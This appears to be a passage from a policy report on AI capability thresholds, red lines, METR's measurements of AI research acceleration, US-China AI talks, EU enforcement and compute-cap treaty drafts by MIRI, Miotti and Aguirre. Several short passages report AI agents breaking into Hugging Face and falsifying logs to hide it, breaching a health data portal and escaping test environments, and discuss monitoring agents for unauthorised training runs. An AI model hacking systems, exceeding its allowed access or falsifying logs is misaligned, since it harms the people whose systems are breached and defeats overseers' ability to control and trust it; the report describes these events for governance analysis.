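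*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, combines both ideas in one definition. A "tripwire" is a capability that calls for strong safeguards once a model has it. AI would cross the tripwire for research if it could do all the tasks of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost, or if, by any mechanism, it made AI capabilities improve dramatically faster than in 2022–2024.

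Karnofsky proposed five criteria for choosing tripwires:

- The capability should be connected to a plausible threat.
- The safeguards against that threat should be hard to put in place, because developers could simply adopt easy ones at once.
- The damage without those safeguards should be very high. Karnofsky looked for a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion.
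- The description should be clear enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Six capabilities made Karnofsky's list, including automated AI research and help with biological weapons. Self-replication was not among them.

The criterion about tests led Karnofsky to the idea of "limit evals", the hardest evaluations that anyone could practically run for a given capability. A limit eval for biological weapons might require the AI to guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test remains that could show this, so Karnofsky suggests that developers should assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Treaty negotiators could use the same rule. Developers would then bear the uncertainty, and some harmless models would become unlawful because no harder test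 was available to show that they were harmless.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two other thresholds, which came from a workshop of 20 experts. Its authors include researchers from Chinese and Western institutions, and two of them, Xudong Pan and Min Yang, had worked on the Fudan studies. One threshold is the point at which AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. A company has reached it if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

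That definition is concrete, but no company will run the experiment. A company would have to estimate the answer from indirect signs, such as how much of its code AI writes, which Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But the share of code doesn't measure productivity. The remaining code might be the hardest part, and staff may spend much of their time deciding what to build and checking what Claude wrote.

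The other threshold concerns rapid improvement. AI crosses it when agents could quickly, for example within a year, reach catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues were highly uncertain whether AI would ever improve in this way, so this threshold might never be crossed. Determining beforehand whether a model had crossed it would require forecasting the result of a year of research that nobody had yet done.

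### METR's measurements and Anthropic's announcement

The most detailed recent evidence on automated research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

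On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It made the announcement in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The threshold applies if a large speed-up is either observed or expected. Anthropic said it based its judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

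There is a good case for acting on expectations, since a rule that requires proof may apply too late. But inspectors can't verify an expectation as they can a test score. Two companies with identical models and data could make different forecasts, and only one would have crossed the line. A treaty would also change companies' incentives. Anthropic could declare its threshold met without having to stop work, whereas a company that expected a ban to follow would have a strong reason to forecast slow progress.

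The announcement did not trigger a halt under Anthropic's policy, and the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month. In 2024 Karnofsky had listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies with policies built around if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, a developer that finds a certain capability in a model must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays development or release only if it needs time to prepare them. A developer that considers its safeguards adequate can therefore continue after crossing the threshold. A red line in a treaty would be much stricter, because it would forbid developers from crossing the threshold at all.

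Whether progress counts as dramatically faster also depends on the starting point. METR tracks the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the time horizon for software and research tasks had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but the estimate in a 2026 update was about four months for recent models. On 20 November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is nearly twice as fast as the trend since 2019 but only about 11% faster than the estimate from earlier in the year. A treaty that prohibited "dramatic acceleration" would have to name a reference period, and a recent period would permit much faster progress than an earlier one.

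The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The 2026 update found about five working hours for the best model it measured, and METR's November report gives up to 27 hours for public models, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figures are not strictly comparable because the tasks have changed, but the upward trend is clear enough. At the latest rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the older rate of doubling every seven months.

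A treaty could use the time horizon as a capability line. If the present trend continued, public models would reach a limit of 40 hours, about a working week, in about two months, and a limit of 160 hours, about a working month, in about nine. Neither figure is obviously the point at which AI can replace a researcher, so a partly arbitrary choice would move the date of crossing by seven months. Clymer and colleagues projected in 2025 that AI agents might complete tasks of a full working week by early 2027, which now looks about right.

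The measurements are becoming less dependable. METR titled its November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. To time a 27-hour task, testers need skilled people to spend more than three working days on it. METR also found that models usually match or beat the humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so testers learn much less from comparing the two.

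Tasks with checkable answers are only part of research. Much of the work is deciding which experiments are worth running or whether a surprising result is real, and these judgements are hard to score. METR reported that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But a treaty line would need a number that rival states could accept, and such numbers are easiest to get for the tasks models already do best.

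### What should follow a crossing

Experts broadly agree on what a good threshold looks like but disagree about what to do when AI crosses one. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part, though not all answered every question. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. The survey ran in September and October 2024, before the first Fudan study, and the University of Oxford's AI governance centre published the results in August 2025.

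Participants generally wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. The thresholds should also be well justified, take account of uncertainty and remain useful as AI advanced, they thought, and neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Many saw conflicts of interest as a problem, since a company that wants to stay below a limit may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not. Participants opposed using training compute alone to decide that a system is unacceptably risky, but disagreed about what role it should play. They also disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds and how many levels there should be.

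Most participants thought that a company whose AI crossed a threshold should disclose this publicly and inform the main stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do. The questionnaire may have made thresholds look more popular than they are, because Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool. Some participants raised doubts about this anyway.

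The survey's definitions help explain why a company can cross its own line and carry on. Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold by both a model's capabilities and the safeguards that would be adequate for them, and a red line by capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. On these definitions, Anthropic met a capability threshold in November. If a treaty set a red line at that threshold, better security or closer monitoring would not make the research lawful.

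Clymer and colleagues also chose safeguards. They described their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and none of their four recommendations would halt research. They say that by the time AI agents automate most internal research, a developer should still understand how its systems are trained, tested and made safe, and should not let AI judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. The developer should also be able to detect agents misusing its computers on a large scale, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. These protections have to work even against agents that try to get around them.

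Developers should meet the other two recommendations by the time AI could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels. They should quickly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the British and American government institutes had no mechanism for tracking such models and tested AI only before public release. Developers should also secure their software well enough to stop well-funded attackers, insiders and the AI itself from taking it. Without that security, someone could steal a system that was still fairly harmless and let it keep improving elsewhere.

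These measures are much weaker than the Beijing statement's line on self-improvement, which requires human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as meaningful approval, and their recommendations don't depend on the answer. The recommendations also let developers build more capable AI as long as their safeguards keep up. That may be difficult, because Clymer and colleagues estimated that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Less than two years after they wrote, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold.

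## What governments have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, no agreement between governments limits how capable AI may be. The United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models, have agreed to talk about AI and to alert each other to serious incidents. Their leaders may also have agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the two governments describe that understanding differently.

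### The United States and China

In September 2026, China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both governments announced another round of the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

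The table quotes each side directly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts from September. The American wording for November comes from a television interview with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese wording comes from the state news agency Xinhua. Both appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

| Subject | United States | China |
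|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI"; next round "by November 2026" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI"; next round "in November 2026" |
| Incidents (September) | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" |

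"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty, because a ban on "super intelligence" in the administration's sense would cover every AI system in use.

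The September texts do not define "incident". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' suggestions about what might count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

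Events in 2026 show how much these suggestions differ. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent had breached a Chinese portal instead without causing damage, Triolo's trigger would call for a warning to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not.

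Triolo also pointed out that each government would need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. A working channel would not itself restrict anything, but it would be useful to a later treaty, since inspectors also need companies to report what happens inside their laboratories.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese outlet UDN then reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced any result since.

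The military understanding is also unclear. Bessent gave more than one version of it in the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions", while in another, "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picked its own target during an operation approved by a general would breach the first version but probably comply with the second. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the US administration has not explained whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

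No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no restriction on military systems. So the only source for the specific commitment is one American official. Xi and President Biden had already made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

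Even the broadest version only specifies who takes part in a decision. It would allow AI of any capability, including superintelligence in the usual sense, to advise that person. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. That would be the passive kind of loss of control, with a human still formally in charge.

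Trump has said explicitly that he does not want limits. Before the September summit, he wrote of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Xi, by contrast, called at the White House for AI development to stay "always under human control", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. In Shenzhen, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he conceded that it had "some bad elements". Xi's phrase comes closer to a loss-of-control red line, but it states an aim without a way to tell whether a particular system meets it.

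Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China did not agree to these restrictions, though they were the measure most likely to hold back AI in either country. They may make Chinese models less capable for a while, but they leave American companies free to continue developing AI.

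Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. McGuire saw the US as ahead but China as close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks. If so, a narrower lead could end the talks just as a limit became more attractive to both sides. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

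### The UN, the White House and the European Union

In September, while Xi was on his way to Washington, other leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly in New York. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the week from the point of view of the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Aguirre leads. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a declaration insisting that humans keep control of AI.

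UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Pacing differs from a red line because slower progress still eventually reaches any given level of capability. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Common testing standards would especially help with red lines, because results on self-replication depend heavily on the test. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted governments to halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself.

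On 29 September, days after Xi had left, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" again means all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and the reported terms concern how the companies supervise their work and include no promise not to build a particular capability. The auditors could still be useful, since any treaty would need people who know how to inspect an AI company.

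Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act places extra duties on providers whose models carry "systemic risk", but it sets no capability limit above which building a model is illegal. A company that lost access to the European market could keep training the same model elsewhere.

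The first big test of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act leaves a gap before a model's release, when a loss-of-control red line is most needed.

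People also disagree about how far EU rules change AI outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. European privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply, and running a second, weaker system elsewhere wasn't worth the cost. Some argue that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller safety documents only for its European customers. Others reply that the EU's code of practice asks for safety measures in the model itself, and that companies are unlikely to pay for a separate model for each market. On that view, a European capability limit might spread, but the EU would have to adopt one first.

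### How well national rules fit a capability line

Schwab and colleagues looked at the measures that twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, had put in place by the end of July 2026. They call these jurisdictions middle powers because none hosts a developer of the most capable models, but their markets and rules still influence how people use AI. The study covers duties to assess serious risks, model evaluation, prohibitions, and incident reporting.

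Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of those areas, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions of it are in guidance and strategy documents, where a mistake does little harm.

The prohibitions are poorly suited to a red line based on capability. They address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so they usually cannot be enforced until harm has occurred. Heron, the hypothetical model that can copy itself but has never done so unasked, would be lawful under most such rules. The count does not measure how much each provision matters, but it suggests that most of these governments would have to write new law to carry out a treaty based on capabilities.

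They would also need inspectors with more authority. Almost every evaluation body in the study lacks the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can fill such gaps at home before they agree internally on which capabilities to prohibit. Their argument seems right for incident reporting, which Triolo also considered a precondition for the US–China channel. It is less convincing for the prohibitions, because a parliament cannot ban a capability until somebody has chosen and defined it.

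The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose criticism the study discusses, doubts that middle powers can constrain the leading developers. Leicht argues that international rules cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, so these countries should concentrate on how people use AI. The study's figures show that middle powers have mostly regulated use so far, but this doesn't settle the question. These countries may have judged their influence sensibly, or they may have written their laws before the danger was clear.

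### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Many governments want to restrict autonomous weapons, and governments have already tried to define them. They are usually described as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, states meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. States left open whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

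In 2025, states still had no consensus definition of autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the US were among the few states that wanted the definition to say "lethal" autonomous weapons. Most others wanted to drop the word because it could create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or destroy objects.

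States also argued over the verb "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and warned that without "identify" the rules might extend to guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the rules too narrow. Bruun and colleagues trace these seemingly technical arguments to the states' vested interests in how many of their own weapons the rules would cover.

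That is a strong reason to expect similar trouble with loss of control. Better science would not end a dispute about "self-improvement" if each side mainly wanted a definition that spared its own research. The US, China and Russia would have to take part in both negotiations. States in Geneva have already disagreed about "human control", which both sides of the Trump–Xi talks invoked in November. By 2025 most states supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" for weapons, but the US denied that existing law requires it, and India and Israel questioned whether it would apply during design as well as use. Weapons are also fairly definite objects with a clear purpose, whereas a general-purpose model may be used for almost anything.

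Other features of the weapons talks make 13 years a poor forecast. The expert group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, and in 2025 it met for only ten days. The US and China could settle a first text between themselves. States have also left slow forums before, concluding the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN. By September 2025, 42 states in the weapons talks were ready to negotiate from an unfinished draft, which suggests that negotiations can begin without a perfect definition.

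An army may gain from a weapon that chooses its own targets, but no government gains from AI that it cannot control. This probably makes it easier for governments to agree on the principle. It helps less with the details, because governments gain from more capable AI up to the point where they lose control, and they disagree about where that point is.

Even a much faster negotiation would be slow compared with AI progress. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, it would grow about a hundredfold in the two years that the weapons experts now have for their draft. If negotiators based a definition on the models available at their first session, those models would be badly out of date by the last.

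## MIRI's draft agreement and its cap on training compute

A treaty could limit training compute, which inspectors can count, so that negotiators would not need to agree on which capabilities are dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, has drafted such a treaty. MIRI thinks building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, and it wants to stop everyone from doing so, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text, in fifteen articles, and the reasons for each article.

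The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors would not have to test for that ability, which nobody could do safely, because the parties would presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the draft's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the numerical limits matter much more than the definition.

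### How the draft works

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. The council would decide by consensus. A technical body beneath it would coordinate inspections and adjust the technical rules, and either government could veto its decisions.

The central rule would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the partly trained model showed worrying abilities. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval.

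People could evade such a cap by collecting chips in secret, so the draft also covers hardware. It measures chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house them at a monitored site. Owners could keep their chips and still use them for permitted work, and large data centres could stay where they are.

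Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A group with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore train a small model quickly but would struggle to train a forbidden one. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so inspectors would also have to know what large sites were being used for. With the techniques of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could, for example, require cables that are fast enough only for running models. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

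The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train a model across scattered computers outside monitored sites
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could do, fund, teach or publish prohibited work. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the technical body could monitor who employs them and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.

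A country that broke the rules or never signed could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware. A party could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

### Why the cap is so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low cap because one set too high could do enormous harm.

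The cap was low even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. There is precedent for setting a limit below existing levels: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the US and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

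The low cap also leaves some margin for better training methods. Scher and colleagues expected that by the time any agreement took effect, models trained at the cap would be more capable, potentially much more.

With the methods of 2025, 10^24 FLOP was probably well within the safe range, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that even the much larger models of the time could not cause loss of control. The cap is therefore a precaution that isn't based on evidence of danger at that scale, and Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. This doesn't show that the cap is too low, because a treaty signed in 2027 would have to cope with the methods of 2027 and later.

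### What stays lawful

The cap applies to new training, so models that exist when the agreement takes effect stay lawful, however much compute went into them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of these, so governments had no feasible way to stop people from using them. The draft instead bans any further training run of more than 10^23 FLOP on an existing model. Better prompts don't count as training, because they leave the weights unchanged.

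Suppose that Heron, the invented model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, already exists on that date. Hospitals can keep using it to read scans. Its developer can adapt it to a new task with up to 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the original training compute, but inspectors must approve any run above 10^22. The articles on training do not specify whether several runs on one model add up, so the approval requirement may be the only thing that stops the developer from improving Heron in stages. The developer can't train a successor with as much compute, or use Heron to search for much better training methods. Heron's ability to copy itself doesn't change what is allowed, because the draft has no red line on self-replication.

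The permitted level of AI therefore depends on when the agreement takes effect. When Scher and colleagues published the draft, the best public models had a time horizon of a few hours. The figure is now up to 27 hours. If the agreement took effect today, Claude Fable 5.2 would stay in use, and so would any stronger models that companies have trained but not released. Each month of delay raises the starting level, and developers who expected a treaty would have good reason to finish their largest training runs before it took effect.

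Scher and colleagues thought it safe to leave existing models running because, as of August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to do much to help create superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training. But Scher and colleagues accepted that if AI could largely automate its own development, governments would also have to control how people run models. Such controls would be more invasive, and checking what a model is used for would be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

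In the July 2026 version of the paper, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still described the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Anthropic's announcement and METR's findings in November 2026 suggest that they may now have done so.

The draft encourages research on narrow applications of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, provided the work does not advance general abilities. But its training cap covers all AI, including narrow systems, and its definition of AI is so broad that Scher and colleagues want to refine it to exclude spellcheckers. A company that wanted to train a drug-discovery model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would need an exemption.

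The technical body could grant an exemption for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology or anything else its director-general deemed safe. The Executive Council would not have to vote, but the US or China could veto the exemption. Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It gives the council 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and *Article IV* requires a two-thirds vote for an exemption. Ten countries could therefore approve a very large training run even if the US and China both objected.

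The website's version is also looser on approvals. A developer may start a monitored run if the agency has not replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. But this version is much stricter on research. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models, and all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. Both versions set the same FLOP limits, so knowing those limits is not enough to tell how much either version permits.

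### Two other ways to set the limit in advance

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. States would have to ban not only training above the cap but also possessing or using any system that exceeded it, with no exemption for existing models. GPT-4, which was already on the market, would have become illegal. So would every downloaded copy of an open model above the cap, and governments could hardly collect them all. One advantage over MIRI's draft is that developers would gain nothing by finishing a large model just before the treaty took effect.

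Anyone who developed or used a system trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as outside audits. Miotti's treaty does not restrict research, and relies on yearly reviews to lower the cap as methods improve. It also bans human-level AI, whatever its training compute, and defines it as AI that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Many current models arguably meet that description, so a strict reading could forbid systems well below the cap.

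How a treaty counts FLOP can change what it permits. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that its operations don't count. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute risks come from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, whereas GPT-4 is general but, in Aguirre's classification, has neither strong autonomy nor the skill of a human expert. According to the Keep the Future Human website, nobody should build a system with all three traits until people can guarantee that it is secure.

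The essay proposes to do this through strict licensing. The developer of such a system would need government approval of a safety plan before training it. Before release, the developer would need a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. The system would also need an off switch that nobody could remove. Developers would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence.

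Aguirre proposes an outright ban that starts at 10^27 FLOP of training, more than anyone had used by March 2025, or at a running speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Aguirre expects these caps to prevent superintelligence but not AGI. The proposal also counts compute more strictly than usual. If a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output, the compute used to train the larger model counts too, so developers can't evade a cap this way.

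How capable AI could become under this proposal depends mostly on what regulators accept as a guarantee. Aguirre wants a numerical probability of failure with a justification, ideally a mathematical proof that, for example, a human can shut the system down. Such proofs are currently feasible only for fairly short programs. Many current AI agents plausibly have all three traits, so regulators who insisted on proof might reject the best models of 2026 even if those models used far less compute than the cap allows. If regulators accepted ordinary test results, developers could lawfully train models up to 10^27 FLOP.

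| | MIRI's draft | Miotti's treaty | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Compute at which oversight begins | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Existing models above the cap | Lawful to run, with limits on further training | Unlawful to own or use | Unlawful to run |
| Research on better training methods | Restricted | No specific restriction | No general restriction |
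| A new model trained like Heron | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful with approval and a safety case |

### Research bans, surveillance and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a compute cap would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous AI, and governments might have to monitor those as well. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or around two years of normal progress. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

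MIRI considers the ban enforceable because so few people do this work. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps hundreds of them are critical. It admits that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach unnoticed. A ban could also conflict with free-speech law. Since 1946 the US has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional.

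The argument about numbers has weakened since 2025, because AI systems now do part of the research. A company could dismiss its researchers and leave AI agents working on the same problems in a monitored data centre. Inspectors might struggle to tell those agents apart from others doing lawful programming.

An authoritarian government could misuse records of where researchers work and what every large data centre is doing. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, and they propose narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. But their comparison depends on someone building a superintelligence that obeys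 its owners, which MIRI itself considers unlikely with present methods. It also won't persuade people who think superintelligence is far away, because the surveillance would begin at once.

Aguirre's plan would require less monitoring of individuals. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could have them build limits into the hardware. The chips would report how much computing they did without revealing data or models. Aguirre concedes that this would look a lot like nationalising computation. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They want governments to prepare without creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

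A halt would also mean giving up the benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their plan, along with losses for industry and the end of the American lead in AI. They argue that people could still use existing models and build narrow ones, and that people would not accept a 10% chance of human extinction in any other field, a figure that many experts consider about right for AI. Someone who put the chance at one in 10,000 might well decide differently, because a halt of several decades could delay treatments for people who are ill now.

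Aguirre thinks humanity might lose "surprisingly little", because human scientists with powerful AI tools could achieve most of what people hope for from AGI. But Aguirre admits that improving one of the three traits tends to improve the others, so it may be hard to keep a very capable and general tool from becoming autonomous. Fist and colleagues note that AI now regularly makes breakthroughs in mathematics, and general-purpose models have produced some of the most famous ones. If the same happens in medicine, humanity will lose more from limits on general AI than Aguirre expected in March 2025.

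## How capable AI could become under a compute cap

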